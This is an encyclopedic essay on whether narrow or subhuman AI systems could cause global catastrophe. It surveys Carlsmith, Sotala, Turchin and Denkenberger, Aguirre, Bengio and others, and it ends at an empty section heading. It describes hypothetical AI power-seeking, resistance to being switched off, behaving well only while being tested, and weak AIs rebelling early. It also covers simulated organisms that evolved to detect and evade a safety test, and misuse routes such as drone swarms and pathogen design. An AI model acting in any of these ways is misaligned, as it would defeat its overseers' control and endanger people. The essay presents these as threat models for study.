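# Risks from narrow AI systems far below human-level general intelligence

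## What "narrow" and "far below human level" mean

Narrow artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does one job or a few similar jobs, such as playing chess, ranking search results, trading shares within milliseconds or steering a missile. Most writing about catastrophic risk from AI concerns systems that would match people at nearly everything. Fewer writers ask whether systems far short of that could cause a catastrophe. Their answers vary a good deal, partly because they often use "narrow" or "subhuman" to describe quite different systems.

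### Narrow AI, general-purpose AI and AGI

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of AI. Governments agreed to support the report at the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and 75 experts contributed to the interim version, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair. It describes narrow AI as "specialised to perform one specific task or a few very similar tasks". General-purpose AI can do a wide variety of tasks, or its developers can adapt it to do them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a possible future system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks, such as reasoning, planning and learning.

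General-purpose AI and AGI have confusingly similar names. "General-purpose" refers only to breadth, so a model that writes, translates and programs is general-purpose even if it does all of these badly. AGI also requires a very high level of skill.

The border between narrow and general-purpose AI is less clear than the definitions suggest. The glossary of the 2024 report uses slightly different wording, defining a narrow system as one that "only performs well" on a small set of tasks. By that definition, a program built only to drive would not count as narrow if it drove badly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second full edition of the review, classifies systems by what they are designed to do, and gives ranking web search results, classifying animal species and playing chess as examples. This definition is more useful for discussing risk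 because badly made single-purpose systems can also do harm.

Many single-purpose products now contain a general-purpose model. Bengio counts such a product as general-purpose, even if its developers have specialised the model for the task. Under this classification, a chatbot that uses a general-purpose model only to answer questions about an airline's baggage rules is not narrow AI.

Protein and genome models are hard to classify as narrow or general. Both the 2024 and the 2026 reports list AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, as general-purpose AI, because a model that can do many different tasks within one field meets their definition. Bengio and colleagues point out that scientists can apply protein-structure models to predicting how proteins interact, finding where small molecules bind and designing short ring-shaped proteins. They put Evo 2, a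 model of genomes, in the same group. But their glossary also has an entry for biological and chemical tools, which it describes as "specialised AI models". Both labels are fair, because such a model can do many tasks in biology but cannot plan a journey or write a letter. Protein and genome models belong in a discussion of whether a system without general intelligence can be dangerous, because their uselessness outside biology matters more to that question than their label.

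Vehicles are also a borderline case. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) classes self-driving cars as narrow systems and leaves them out of scope, while Bengio and colleagues list several robotics and navigation models as general-purpose.

### Three ways to be below human level

The label "below human level" can cover machines with very different abilities, and it would be odd to expect the same dangers from each. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone scores machines on ten abilities, with 100 as the human mark on each, and averages the results. A chess program that gets 150 for chess and zero for the rest averages 15. So does a weak program that gets 15 on every ability. A third machine, with 110 on eight abilities and 20 on the other two, averages 92, which is also below human level.

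The chess program represents specialists with one superhuman ability. Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, gave real examples in a 2017 essay, *Smart Machines Are Not a Threat to Humanity*. IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go master Lee Sedol by four games to one. Both needed a person to move the pieces on a physical board. Bundy expected future programs to be "super-intelligent in a narrow area and incredibly dumb everywhere else" too. Specialists need not be superhuman. Tartan Racing, the driverless car that won a US military research agency's contest in 2007, could drive safely in traffic but do nothing else.

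Systems that are weak at everything attract less attention, since few people would want one. GPT-2, the most advanced language model of 2019, is an example. According to Bengio, it could not reliably produce a coherent paragraph and could not always count to ten. It was broad, because it would attempt almost any kind of writing, but it did nearly all of it poorly. Any danger from such a system has to come from something other than its skill, such as the number of copies or what people have connected it to.

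Other models are broad but have gaps in their abilities. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues described leading systems that answered expert-level science questions but struggled to count the objects in a picture. Researchers call this unevenness "jagged", and some now try to measure it. The gaps change over time, and by November 2026 testers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, were reporting gaps in judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such a model is far more capable than GPT-2, and is below human level only in the sense that it has not reached AGI.

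### Hazard, exposure and risk

Risk analysts distinguish between hazard, exposure and risk. Bengio and colleagues define a hazard as any event or activity that could cause harm, and a risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a United Nations reference page, defines exposure as the situation of people, buildings and other assets in places where a hazard could strike. For example, if a faulty control program might open the gates of a dam by mistake, the program is the hazard, the town downstream is the exposure, and the risk combines the probability of a flood with the number of people it would drown.

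Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), put the parts together in a formula:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

Vulnerability is how easily the people or things exposed to the hazard come to harm. The multiplication signs indicate only that the factors interact, and the formula isn't meant for calculating with numbers. The example given is a chemical plant that might leak. Its owners can use less dangerous chemicals (a smaller hazard), build far from towns (less exposure) or give the workers protective clothing (less vulnerability).

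An AI system's abilities directly affect only one term in the formula. People decide where to install a program and what protections to put around it, so a crude program in charge of the dam can carry more risk than a brilliant one on an isolated computer. This does not show that crude programs can cause a catastrophe, which would also require enough people or vital systems to depend on them at once.

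### Catastrophic and existential

There is no agreed threshold for a global catastrophe. In *Components of Global Catastrophic Risks*, the Global Challenges Foundation has in mind harm to many millions or even billions of people, and doubts that an exact cut-off would be meaningful. In a risk assessment that the research organisation RAND carried out under a US law, Van Abel, Yonekura and colleagues (2024) use the term for events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at a global scale", and reserve "existential" for human extinction.

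In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines existential risk more widely, to include both the extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and any permanent, drastic loss of its potential. A collapse with survivors therefore counts if they never recover. Bostrom borrows a comparison from another philosopher, Derek Parfit, to show the difference between global and existential catastrophes. A nuclear war that kills everyone is existential, but one that kills 99 per cent of humanity is a global catastrophe and not an existential one if the survivors eventually rebuild.

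The gap between the two thresholds is very large, and an argument about one may not apply to the other. Someone can consistently believe that a trading program could wreck the world economy but that none could cause human extinction.

### Misuse, accident and structural harm

Harms also differ in how they come about. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, distinguish three routes:

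- Misuse: someone uses AI to do wrong, as when an attacker fits a small drone with target recognition and a bomb.
- Accident: a system behaves in a way that nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits someone.
- Structural harm: AI changes the situation people are in, so that even sensible people make dangerous choices. If better image analysis let one nuclear power find another's hidden missiles and submarines, the threatened side might feel it had to strike early, although every system worked as designed.

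One proposed historical parallel for structural harm is the European railway network of 1914. Its interlocking timetables forced governments to decide quickly whether to mobilise their armies fully or not at all. On one reading, this helped start the First World War, though historians still dispute how much the railways mattered.

Real cases tend to mix the routes. In 2018, an Uber test car killed someone. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but Uber's engineers had turned that function off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. Commentators had blamed the car's vision system, but a better one would not have prevented the accident.

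### Where the question came from

In *How Much Longer Before Our First AI Catastrophe?*, a 2013 article on the science site io9, George Dvorsky expected "an era of weak and narrow artificial intelligence" to come before any machine with general intelligence, and thought it might be among the most dangerous periods in history. "Weak" is an old technical term for the opposite of "strong", or human-like, AI. Dvorsky meant programs that match or exceed people in one area but have no common sense outside it.

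Dvorsky's argument has three parts, each with an example. First, programs act faster than people can follow. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, US share prices fell by about 9 per cent within minutes, and automated trading made the fall worse. Second, people are connecting more and more of their infrastructure. The Morris worm of 1988, a self-copying program that a Cornell student wrote to measure the size of the internet, disrupted thousands of computers for days. Third, engineers don't always know why a program succeeds or fails, which makes its mistakes hard to anticipate. IBM's Watson beat the best human players of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011 but also answered "Toronto" to a question about US cities, and its lead researcher admitted to not knowing why it got particular questions right or wrong.

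None of these was a catastrophe. The worm had little or no intelligence, and more than half of the fall in share prices reversed within about twenty minutes. The larger claim, that a narrow system might black out a power grid or bring down the world economy, is an extrapolation to the 2040s, when Dvorsky expected infrastructure to be far more brittle. The article contains no estimate of how likely such a disaster is, and Dvorsky expected it to be containable, though only just.

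In February 2023, a poster raised the question again on LessWrong, an online forum where many people who work on AI safety write, asking why researchers were "generally dismissive" of the idea that "a subhuman level AI could pose an existential risk". The poster's example of such a risk was a model able to produce biological weapons, particularly in the hands of someone with malicious or misguided intentions. Several people who replied treated such a model as a tool and the danger as a biosecurity problem.

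Dvorsky worried mostly about accidents and about a disaster that people would survive, while the poster asked about misuse that causes existential harm. "Subhuman" is also a strange word for the weapons model, which would have to be at least as good as a trained biologist at the one task that makes it frightening. Such a specialist has little in common with a program that is bad at everything.

### Which systems still fit the description

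It is no longer natural to think of chatbots as subhuman AI, as it was in early 2023. METR rates software tasks by how long a human expert would need to complete them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that in March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could complete about half of the tasks that take an expert around 12 hours. The estimate is rough (5.3 to 66 hours) because the model had nearly exhausted METR's supply of hard tasks. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) recounts that the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check mathematical arguments, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs.

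Frontier general models are no longer far below human level, even if they still fall short in some areas. In December 2026, the systems that are still far below human-level general intelligence are mainly specialized ones, such as scientific models of proteins and genomes, industrial control and trading software, weapons guidance systems, and most driving systems. Computer worms and other self-spreading programs also qualify, and many of them are weak by any measure. Old or very small language models qualify too, and they remain in use because they are cheap to run.

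Writers take four main positions on whether such systems could cause a catastrophe. Some hold that a catastrophe on the largest scale would require general intelligence, because a machine would have to plan, adapt and overcome human resistance in many areas at once. Others think a single ability is enough if it is strong enough and of the right kind, such as skill at designing pathogens or breaking into computers. Bundy and others who worry about machines that are "too dumb" think the larger danger is that simple systems will fail in ordinary ways after people have trusted them with too much. Still others reject the idea of a single scale of intelligence, on which a machine could be above or below a human, and prefer to ask what a particular system can do and in what surroundings.

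## The view that catastrophe needs general intelligence

Many people who work on AI safety think the gravest danger begins only when machines approach or exceed the breadth of human intelligence. On this view, a narrow system can cause a car accident or a stock market crash, but people can switch it off and repair the damage. A machine that understood its situation, made plans and resisted attempts to stop it would be a different kind of threat. A popular comparison is with gorillas, whose survival now depends on humans, a weaker but more intelligent species.

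Some philosophers think AI could cause a catastrophe only if it had general intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, describes a 2021 paper in which Müller and Cannon argued that AI would threaten humanity only if it could reflect on its own goals and change them. Müller and Cannon also expected a machine with that ability to seek ethical coherence, so it might well drop a destructive goal. But Bales and colleagues point out that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without examining their own goals in this way. Most people who worry about powerful AI have less demanding criteria for what makes it dangerous.

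### Carlsmith's three conditions

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives one of the most detailed versions of the worry. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. It concerns systems that meet three conditions:

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, or military and political strategy.
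- Agentic planning: the system makes plans and carries them out in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world to work out what its actions would lead to.
- Strategic awareness: that model is broad and accurate enough to represent what the system could achieve by gaining and keeping power over people and its surroundings.

A thermostat does not plan, while AlphaGo plans by looking ahead through possible moves. But AlphaGo models only the Go board, so it has no strategic awareness. Carlsmith tentatively says that self-driving cars also plan without strategic awareness. A strategically aware system could work out, about as well as a person, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use the answers in its plans.

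Carlsmith's argument for catastrophe has six steps: (1) by 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build such systems; (2) people will have strong incentives to build them; (3) it will be much harder to build one that never seeks power in unintended ways than one that looks good enough to use; (4) some will seek power and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage; (5) this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe. In April 2021 Carlsmith put the chance that all six steps hold at about 5 per cent, and a year later raised it to more than 10 per cent. These are rough personal judgements, and Carlsmith described the original figure as highly unstable.

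### Why such a system would resist correction

The argument depends on instrumental convergence, the claim that some things, such as money, computing power and staying switched on, help with almost any goal. Bales and colleagues give the example of a system whose only goal is to prove theorems. It could use money to hire research assistants or buy more computing power, and it cannot prove anything once someone has turned it off. A system that can plan and understands its situation may therefore seek power without valuing power for its own sake.

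Carlsmith contrasts this with ordinary technological disasters. Contamination from a nuclear accident is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread or to outwit the people cleaning it. An AI system that does not seek power can do great harm, but mostly with the power it already has, and it will not fight to keep that power when people intervene. Carlsmith therefore finds it much harder to see why people would fail to contain the problem before it reached an existential scale. Tools such as aircraft are also easier to test, because a system that wanted to be deployed and knew it was being tested would have a reason to behave well until the test was over.

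Instrumental convergence is disputed. According to Bales and colleagues, one philosopher who examined the usual list of subgoals concluded that only some of them are useful for most goals. Others object that only the goals real systems end up with matter, and that these may not be typical of all possible goals. In a February 2025 essay, Carlsmith admitted that he had left the idea too vague. A system that has some reason to seek power will do so only if it looks better than the alternatives, given the chance of failure and the time available. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from stealing extra computing power, but it would not have time to do so.

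Things that copy themselves are an awkward exception to the contrast between tools and agents. Carlsmith acknowledges in a footnote that germs and computer viruses are more like power-seeking AI than fallout is, although they have no relevant intelligence. Another footnote describes how the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to limit how fast some simulated organisms reproduced. After each mutation, his program timed the mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop copying while it lasted. When Ofria randomised the test's inputs to disguise it, they evolved a way for some of them to pass by chance.

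No organism in the simulation understood what a test was. Natural selection produced the kind of deception that Carlsmith fears could result from planning. But Ofria could still have turned off the computer, so the case shows only that a mindless system can defeat a particular safety check, which is far easier than resisting everything that people might try.

### How much generality the argument requires

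Carlsmith's "advanced capability" is a less demanding standard than AGI. A system needs to beat the best humans only at some set of tasks that bring power, and it can be poor at the rest. Bales and colleagues likewise say the wider debate does not depend on a single thing called general intelligence, and they suggest "supercapability" as a better name for what matters. They add that AI could gain power without being brilliant, either because capable systems are easy to copy and could become very numerous, or because people could hand over control, as an army might with its drones.

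Carlsmith gives examples of specialised AI systems that could be very dangerous, including one skilled at breaking into computers and copying itself, and one that can design a new virus. He still thinks specialisation can reduce the risk, because a system that is good at one kind of scientific research, but not at hacking, persuasion or military strategy, seems to him much less dangerous than a general system and about as useful for curing cancer.

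Carlsmith's argument requires breadth mainly because it requires strategic awareness. A system that models only proteins cannot represent its owners, the computer it runs on or the possibility that someone will turn it off. The argument therefore requires a broad understanding of the world but only a few outstanding skills, so a machine could meet its requirements while being worse than people at most jobs. AlphaFold and trading programs lack that broad understanding, however well they perform their tasks.

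This leaves it unclear how capable a system must be to be dangerous. Carlsmith deliberately set the threshold low enough to include some systems that may not be very threatening, and doubts that any level of capability is both necessary and sufficient for serious risk. By 2025, Carlsmith thought existing AI agents already met many of the conditions about planning and motivation.

### Answers to the 2023 forum question

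People who replied to the 2023 forum question about subhuman AI gave several reasons for their field's lack of interest in it. One was that AI would be subhuman only briefly before becoming superhuman, a view held especially by those who expected very rapid progress.

For general-purpose models, this has held up well, since less than four years later one of them helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. But specialised systems do not disappear when general ones overtake them. Carlsmith expected the first dangerous agents to arrive in a world already full of other AI systems, some with large effects. He also hopes that weaker agents will misbehave in ways that people notice and can correct, but a shorter weak stage leaves less time to learn from them. Even a long warning may not be enough. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and the climate is still warming.

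Another answer was that the problem belongs to biosecurity. If the weapons model is only a tool, the real source of danger is the person using it, and the problem would have little to do with alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. This is a reasonable way to divide the work between experts, but a tool that lets more people attempt an attack, or makes each attempt more likely to succeed, adds to the risk whichever field studies it.

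Respondents also pointed out that few people want to destroy the world. A superhuman AI might do so without anyone intending it, but a tool for designing weapons would need a user who wanted to. This is less reassuring the more people can use the tool. Suppose that one person in a hundred million would like to cause such a disaster. If a thousand people could use the tool, almost certainly none of them would want this, but if a billion could, about ten would. The argument also doesn't apply to accidents, because they don't require anyone to want a disaster.

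The last reason was that the remedies differ. Reducing the risk from weak AI mostly means controlling how people use it, while superhuman AI raises new technical problems. This is probably the best explanation of why alignment researchers paid so little attention to weak systems, and it would hold even if those systems posed a large risk.

### Why a specialist depends on help

In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) point out that complex attacks rarely depend on one skill. Planning a biological attack or a computer break-in takes a combination of reasoning, coding and knowledge of the field. A system with one great strength and many weaknesses would need people to fill the gaps, so it is arguably less likely to escape human control than one with more even abilities.

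Morris and colleagues also propose watching a model's capability floor, the lowest level it reaches on any ability tested. A model with a very low floor is unlikely to have much effect on society, even if it is excellent at a few things. For example, a model that is outstanding at mathematics can achieve little without some memory or ability to plan. In their view, a rising floor is a warning sign because it makes it easier for dangerous specialist skills to develop.

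Some invented numbers show why a weak link matters so much. Suppose an attack has five steps, each calling for a different skill, and fails if any step fails:

- A specialist with a 99 per cent chance at one step and a 10 per cent chance at each of the others succeeds about once in 10,000 attempts.
- A generalist with a 70 per cent chance at every step succeeds about 17 per cent of the time, although the specialist is far better at its own step.
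- The same specialist, in the hands of people who have a 70 per cent chance at each of the other four steps, succeeds about 24 per cent of the time.

If those people had a 1 per cent chance of completing the hard step without the machine, their overall chance of success would be about 0.24 per cent. The machine would make them roughly a hundred times more likely to succeed. The integration argument is therefore strong when a machine acts alone but weak when people can supply the planning and other missing skills.

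Morris and colleagues partly accept this. They warn of a "Golem Problem", in which a system with superhuman ability in one area but no common sense makes misuse and accidents more likely. They also warn that a sudden jump in the ability to find software flaws could endanger power grids or banks before anyone had improved the defences. They offer reassurance only about a system escaping human control by itself. They propose an index of how uneven a model's abilities are, but they have not tested whether uneven models are safer and call for research to find out.

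Other AI systems can also supply abilities that one system lacks. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), also from Google DeepMind, describes how a group of limited agents might write a financial report. One finds news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third writes code to analyse them, and a coordinating agent puts the results together. No single agent could have produced the report. Tomašev and colleagues think that general intelligence might first appear in such a group, and that nobody might notice at first. They think the group might set its own objectives and hire people for narrow jobs.

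Carlsmith gives a similar example, in which separate programs propose plans for a company, predict how much the plans would earn, check whether people would consider them legal and ethical, and divide them into tasks. Together the programs run the company, though none of them has that goal. A complex attack would still require a combination of skills, but testing each system separately could miss that combination.

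### Building tools instead of AGI

If the danger comes from a combination of properties, one response is to build useful systems that lack at least one of them. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre describes AGI as a system with high autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (breadth and adaptability) and intelligence (skill at mental tasks). He wants governments to prevent anyone from combining all three at or above the level of the most capable humans. He proposes measures including legal limits on the computing power used to train and run AI, and strict liability for companies whose systems are strong in all three. Developers would concentrate instead on "Tool AI" that assists people without replacing them. Tools would still carry risks, but Aguirre thinks societies can govern those as they govern the risks of other powerful technologies.

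The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Aguirre co-founded, has proposed rules based on this idea. Its *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) sorts AI systems into five tiers, mostly by how many of the three properties each has to a high degree.

| Tier | What puts a system there | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
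| 1 | Strong in one, such as AlphaFold or GPT-3 | Nothing | Safety audits by national authorities |
| 2 | Strong in two, such as OpenAI's o3 | Registration | Official approval of a numerical limit on the risk of major harm |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | Mathematical proof that the system meets safety requirements |
| 4 | More than 10²⁷ calculations in training, or 10²⁰ a second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

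AlphaFold is in Tier 1 because it is neither general nor autonomous, although it predicts protein structures better than any human. GPT-3 is also in Tier 1 because it could attempt many tasks but was not very good at them. A narrow system can still be in Tier 2. For example, a trading program that acted without supervision and matched human experts would belong there because it would be strong in two properties.

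But the count doesn't measure what a system is good at. A model that was no more general or autonomous than AlphaFold, but designed pathogens as well as AlphaFold predicts protein structures, would also be in Tier 1. Its developers could train it without registering it, and the authorities would have to examine it only before release, which would be too late if someone had already stolen it.

The engineer Eric Drexler makes an economic argument for tools in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argues that AI is valuable because it performs tasks, and that a large collection of services could perform them without a single all-purpose agent. One service might translate languages at a superhuman level, while others developed new services as people needed them. Together they could do everything expected of a superintelligent machine. Drexler does not consider this approach safe in itself,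 because the services could help malicious people or make it easier to build the dangerous agents they were meant to replace.

Carlsmith doubts that market demand will be limited to tools. Many jobs, such as running a company or a series of experiments, need long-term planning. A person supervising several separate programs may also slow them down, which gives competitors a reason to automate the whole job. One general system is also more convenient than several narrow ones, just as a phone is more convenient than a separate torch, camera and microphone. But in 2025 Carlsmith thought that people could probably get a large amount of useful intellectual labour without the dangerous kind of agent, by using systems that lack coherent planning or strategic awareness, or that pursue only short-term goals.

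In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose keeping AI general but removing its goals. They accept that narrowing an AI's knowledge to one field would reduce the risk, and call less general AI "an obvious approach", but they don't want to give up the benefits of general systems. Their "Scientist AI" would have broad knowledge but no goals of its own and no means of acting on the world. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. It could help scientists, or check an AI agent's proposed actions and block those too likely to cause harm.

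These designs reflect a disagreement about the source of danger. Aguirre treats generality as one of three ingredients, any of which can be removed to make a system safer. Bengio and colleagues hold that a system can know a great deal about everything and still be safe if it has no goals. If they are right, general intelligence does not make a machine turn against people, but it would greatly increase the danger from one that did.

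Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a mathematical argument for this design. Its training data would record most statements as things that somebody said, so the model would learn to explain why people say things, without imitating them. Its developers would never reward a prediction for what happened after they released it. Under stated assumptions, they prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

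Chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when all possible predictors are grouped by how well they score in training. C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a serious disaster would require many coordinated false answers, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards causing one. They have not measured either number for a real system.

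The proof covers only dangers that arise within the predictor. It does not cover errors caused by too little data, agents that other people build around the predictor, or deliberate misuse. The guarantee would still hold if someone used the predictor's accurate answers about pathogens to make a weapon.

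## The view that one dangerous ability is enough

Some writers think a machine could cause a global catastrophe with a single ability, provided it is strong enough and of the right kind. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) argues that a machine able to hack computer systems or create biological weapons would be a serious threat even if it could not drive a car or fold clothes. The machine would not have to seek power either, since malicious or reckless people could do just as much damage with it.

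That is hard to dispute, but it leaves open which abilities are dangerous enough, who would use them and whether people could recover afterwards.

### Turchin and Denkenberger's classification

*Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) is the fullest attempt to list the possibilities. Turchin and Denkenberger describe several dozen ways in which AI could kill everyone or end civilisation. They count only these outcomes as catastrophes, a stricter standard than most writers use.

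They sort the scenarios by the power of the AI and by agency, meaning whose decisions or mistakes would cause the disaster. More powerful systems will probably come later, so sorting by power gives an idea of how long people have to prepare. Sorting by agency suggests whom to watch or restrain, whether scientists, states, society as a whole or the machine.

The three main levels of power, from lowest to highest, are narrow AI, "young" AI and "mature" AI. Young AI is slightly better than most people and has begun to improve itself, and mature AI has taken over the world. Narrow AI has two rows, one for the systems of 2018 and one for "robotic brains", which could drive cars, fly military drones or run household robots.

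| Main cause | Narrow AI of 2018 | "Robotic brains" |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | Accident in critical infrastructure | Wrong command to a robot army |
| Human terror | AI in dangerous biotechnology | Swarms of killer drones |
| People taking risks for gain | Decisive advantage over rivals | Early use of untested AI |
| The AI's errors and bugs | (blank) | Ransomware that improves itself |
| Many agents interacting | Unemployment | An economy that has no need of people |
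| AI used as a tool | Help with other weapons of mass destruction | A super-addictive drug |
| Lack of more powerful AI | (blank) | Other catastrophic risks go uncontrolled |

The full table also has columns for machines that pursue harmful goals, which Turchin and Denkenberger leave blank for narrow AI. They think narrow systems depend mainly on humans, so methods for controlling a superintelligence would probably not help. Some entries are odd. The table includes unemployment, although their introduction says they will not discuss it. The "decisive advantage" might come from an AI that helped a superpower's secret service play world politics like a board game. But politics has no fixed rules, and a system good at it would hardly be narrow.

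Their most detailed scenario for narrow AI is a self-spreading program with some intelligence. It would understand much less than a person but might be superhuman at finding security flaws or writing deceptive emails, and it could adapt itself to many kinds of hardware. The harm would depend on how many machines it reached and what those machines could do. To do serious harm, it would have to get into a great many home robots but only a few nuclear weapons control systems.

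Turchin and Denkenberger concede that a program affecting only one kind of target would not cause extinction. That would require many such programs to strike at once, or a single program, designed for maximum damage, to reach almost every computerised system. If the programs appeared gradually, antivirus companies could prepare for them and people could turn off the most vulnerable systems.

But turning systems off could be dangerous too. Turchin and Denkenberger expect power generation, transport and food production, which once worked without computers, to become completely dependent on them. A long shutdown would then leave people without food, heating and medicine. Nuclear plants and dams would also become hazardous, because they need constant maintenance. An accident could have the same effect as an attack, although the article does not show that any existing failure could spread worldwide.

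The remaining entry, help with other weapons, needs no self-spreading program. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine a person who uses narrow AI to work out the most dangerous genomes and then releases many viruses at once. *AI and Cheap Weapons*, a later essay, describes a similar risk from AI that is superhuman only in biological engineering. Such an AI might help people make "mirror life", organisms whose molecules are mirror images of the usual ones. Immune systems might fail to recognise them.

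Turchin and Denkenberger call many AI risks "orphaned", meaning that somebody has described them in print but researchers no longer discuss them. They think public debate concentrates on mild harms, such as lost jobs, and on a superintelligence that destroys humanity while pursuing some random goal, with little attention to scenarios between the two, such as viruses with narrow AI. They suggest that some risks are more fashionable than others, and that some drop out of discussion because of conflicts between groups of researchers.

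Turchin and Denkenberger may be right about the neglect, but a risk can also attract little attention because it is unlikely. They leave the relative probabilities of their scenarios to future work, so the table shows only the variety of possible disasters.

### How many drones it would take

In *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, Turchin did try to put numbers on one entry. Slaughterbots are small drones that recognise and kill people. They come from a fictional video that the Future of Life Institute published in 2017.

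Turchin calculates the cost of one drone for each of 10 billion people. At $30 apiece, the price of a cheap camera drone at the time, the drones would cost $300 billion, and delivery would add to that. Turchin assumes a superpower would pay at most $100 billion for such a weapon, so each drone would have to cost no more than $10. Mass production might reduce the price to about $1.30.

Drone swarms would need more than a low price to pose this threat. Small drones could fly for only about ten minutes, so they would need a much longer range or larger craft to carry them. Defences would have to lag behind. States would also need a reason to build enormous swarms that could attack civilians, such as an arms race or a world war. Finally, AGI would have to come late, because otherwise a superintelligence might appear before anyone had built the swarms. Late AGI looks much less likely now than it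 did in 2018, although cheap killer drones could still do harm if a stronger AI existed.

Turchin roughly estimates the chance of extinction from drone swarms alone at about 1 per cent. He thinks a larger disaster in which drones play a part is much more likely. In a world war, nuclear weapons might destroy cities and bunkers while biological weapons reached remote places, and drones could attack the lightly protected targets in between. Even if swarms killed nine-tenths of humanity, the rest could survive unless something else killed them.

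Turchin writes out a program of a few lines to show how little intelligence the killing might require: find a human, kill the human, repeat. The program omits most of the difficulty, because a drone needs good vision and navigation to find anyone, and somebody must first build and distribute billions of drones. But these are problems of engineering and money, and a state could solve them without artificial general intelligence.

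Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, who examine military AI as a global catastrophic risk, discuss barriers and disincentives to using such swarms. They also describe six ways in which AI in or around nuclear weapons and their command systems could increase the danger. In those cases the weapons already exist, so the AI only has to affect whether somebody uses them.

### Crucial capabilities

Kaj Sotala came to a similar view by thinking about much more powerful machines. Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* lists ways AI could become dangerous without being superintelligent. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) argues that people worry about superintelligence because it would, by assumption, have all the mental abilities needed to take over the world. On this reasoning, an AI with only those abilities would be just as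 worrying, even if it were poor at everything else.

Sotala calls such abilities "crucial capabilities" and concentrates on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. A dangerous machine would need to excel only in the dimensions of intelligence that matter for causing harm. This also answers the common criticism that no machine can simply be "superintelligent" because intelligence has many dimensions.

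How skilled an AI would have to be to be dangerous depends on its surroundings. The same skill at biological warfare is less dangerous in a world with strong defences against disease. Authority can also matter more than skill, since whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal needs only ordinary human intelligence to start a world war.

Sotala also lowers the standard for how much power an AI must gain. Bostrom's book on superintelligence described a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources that would let an AI dominate the world. Sotala adds the "major strategic advantage", a smaller lead that is still large enough for the AI to threaten a global catastrophe. Sotala counts a risk as catastrophic if it could seriously harm people around the world and cause at least ten million deaths. The lower standard also covers disasters in which the AI never dominates the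 world, such as one that destroys both humanity and the AI itself.

With the lower standard, dangerous behaviour could also start earlier. An AI that expected to become all-powerful might wait until it was sure of winning, but a weaker one might attack early if it thought a rival would soon overtake it. In one of Sotala's scenarios, many unimpressive AIs rebel even though they are unlikely to succeed, because they expect their chances only to get worse. People eventually contain them, but some do catastrophic damage first.

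An AI that weighs its chances and decides to rebel is not narrow in the ordinary sense, because it can plan and understands something about its own situation. Sotala's chapter is mainly about AI with general intelligence, though Sotala writes in the abstract that crucial capabilities could emerge anywhere between "near-term 'narrow AI'" and superintelligence. A program that designs proteins might have such a capability but would never decide to attack anyone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives the example of a future self-driving car that outperforms every human driver but has so little generality that the risk of losing control of it is negligible. The danger from a narrow system with a crucial capability therefore comes mostly from misuse and accidents, and Sotala's scenarios of rebellion are little evidence for that danger.

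### How separate paths add up

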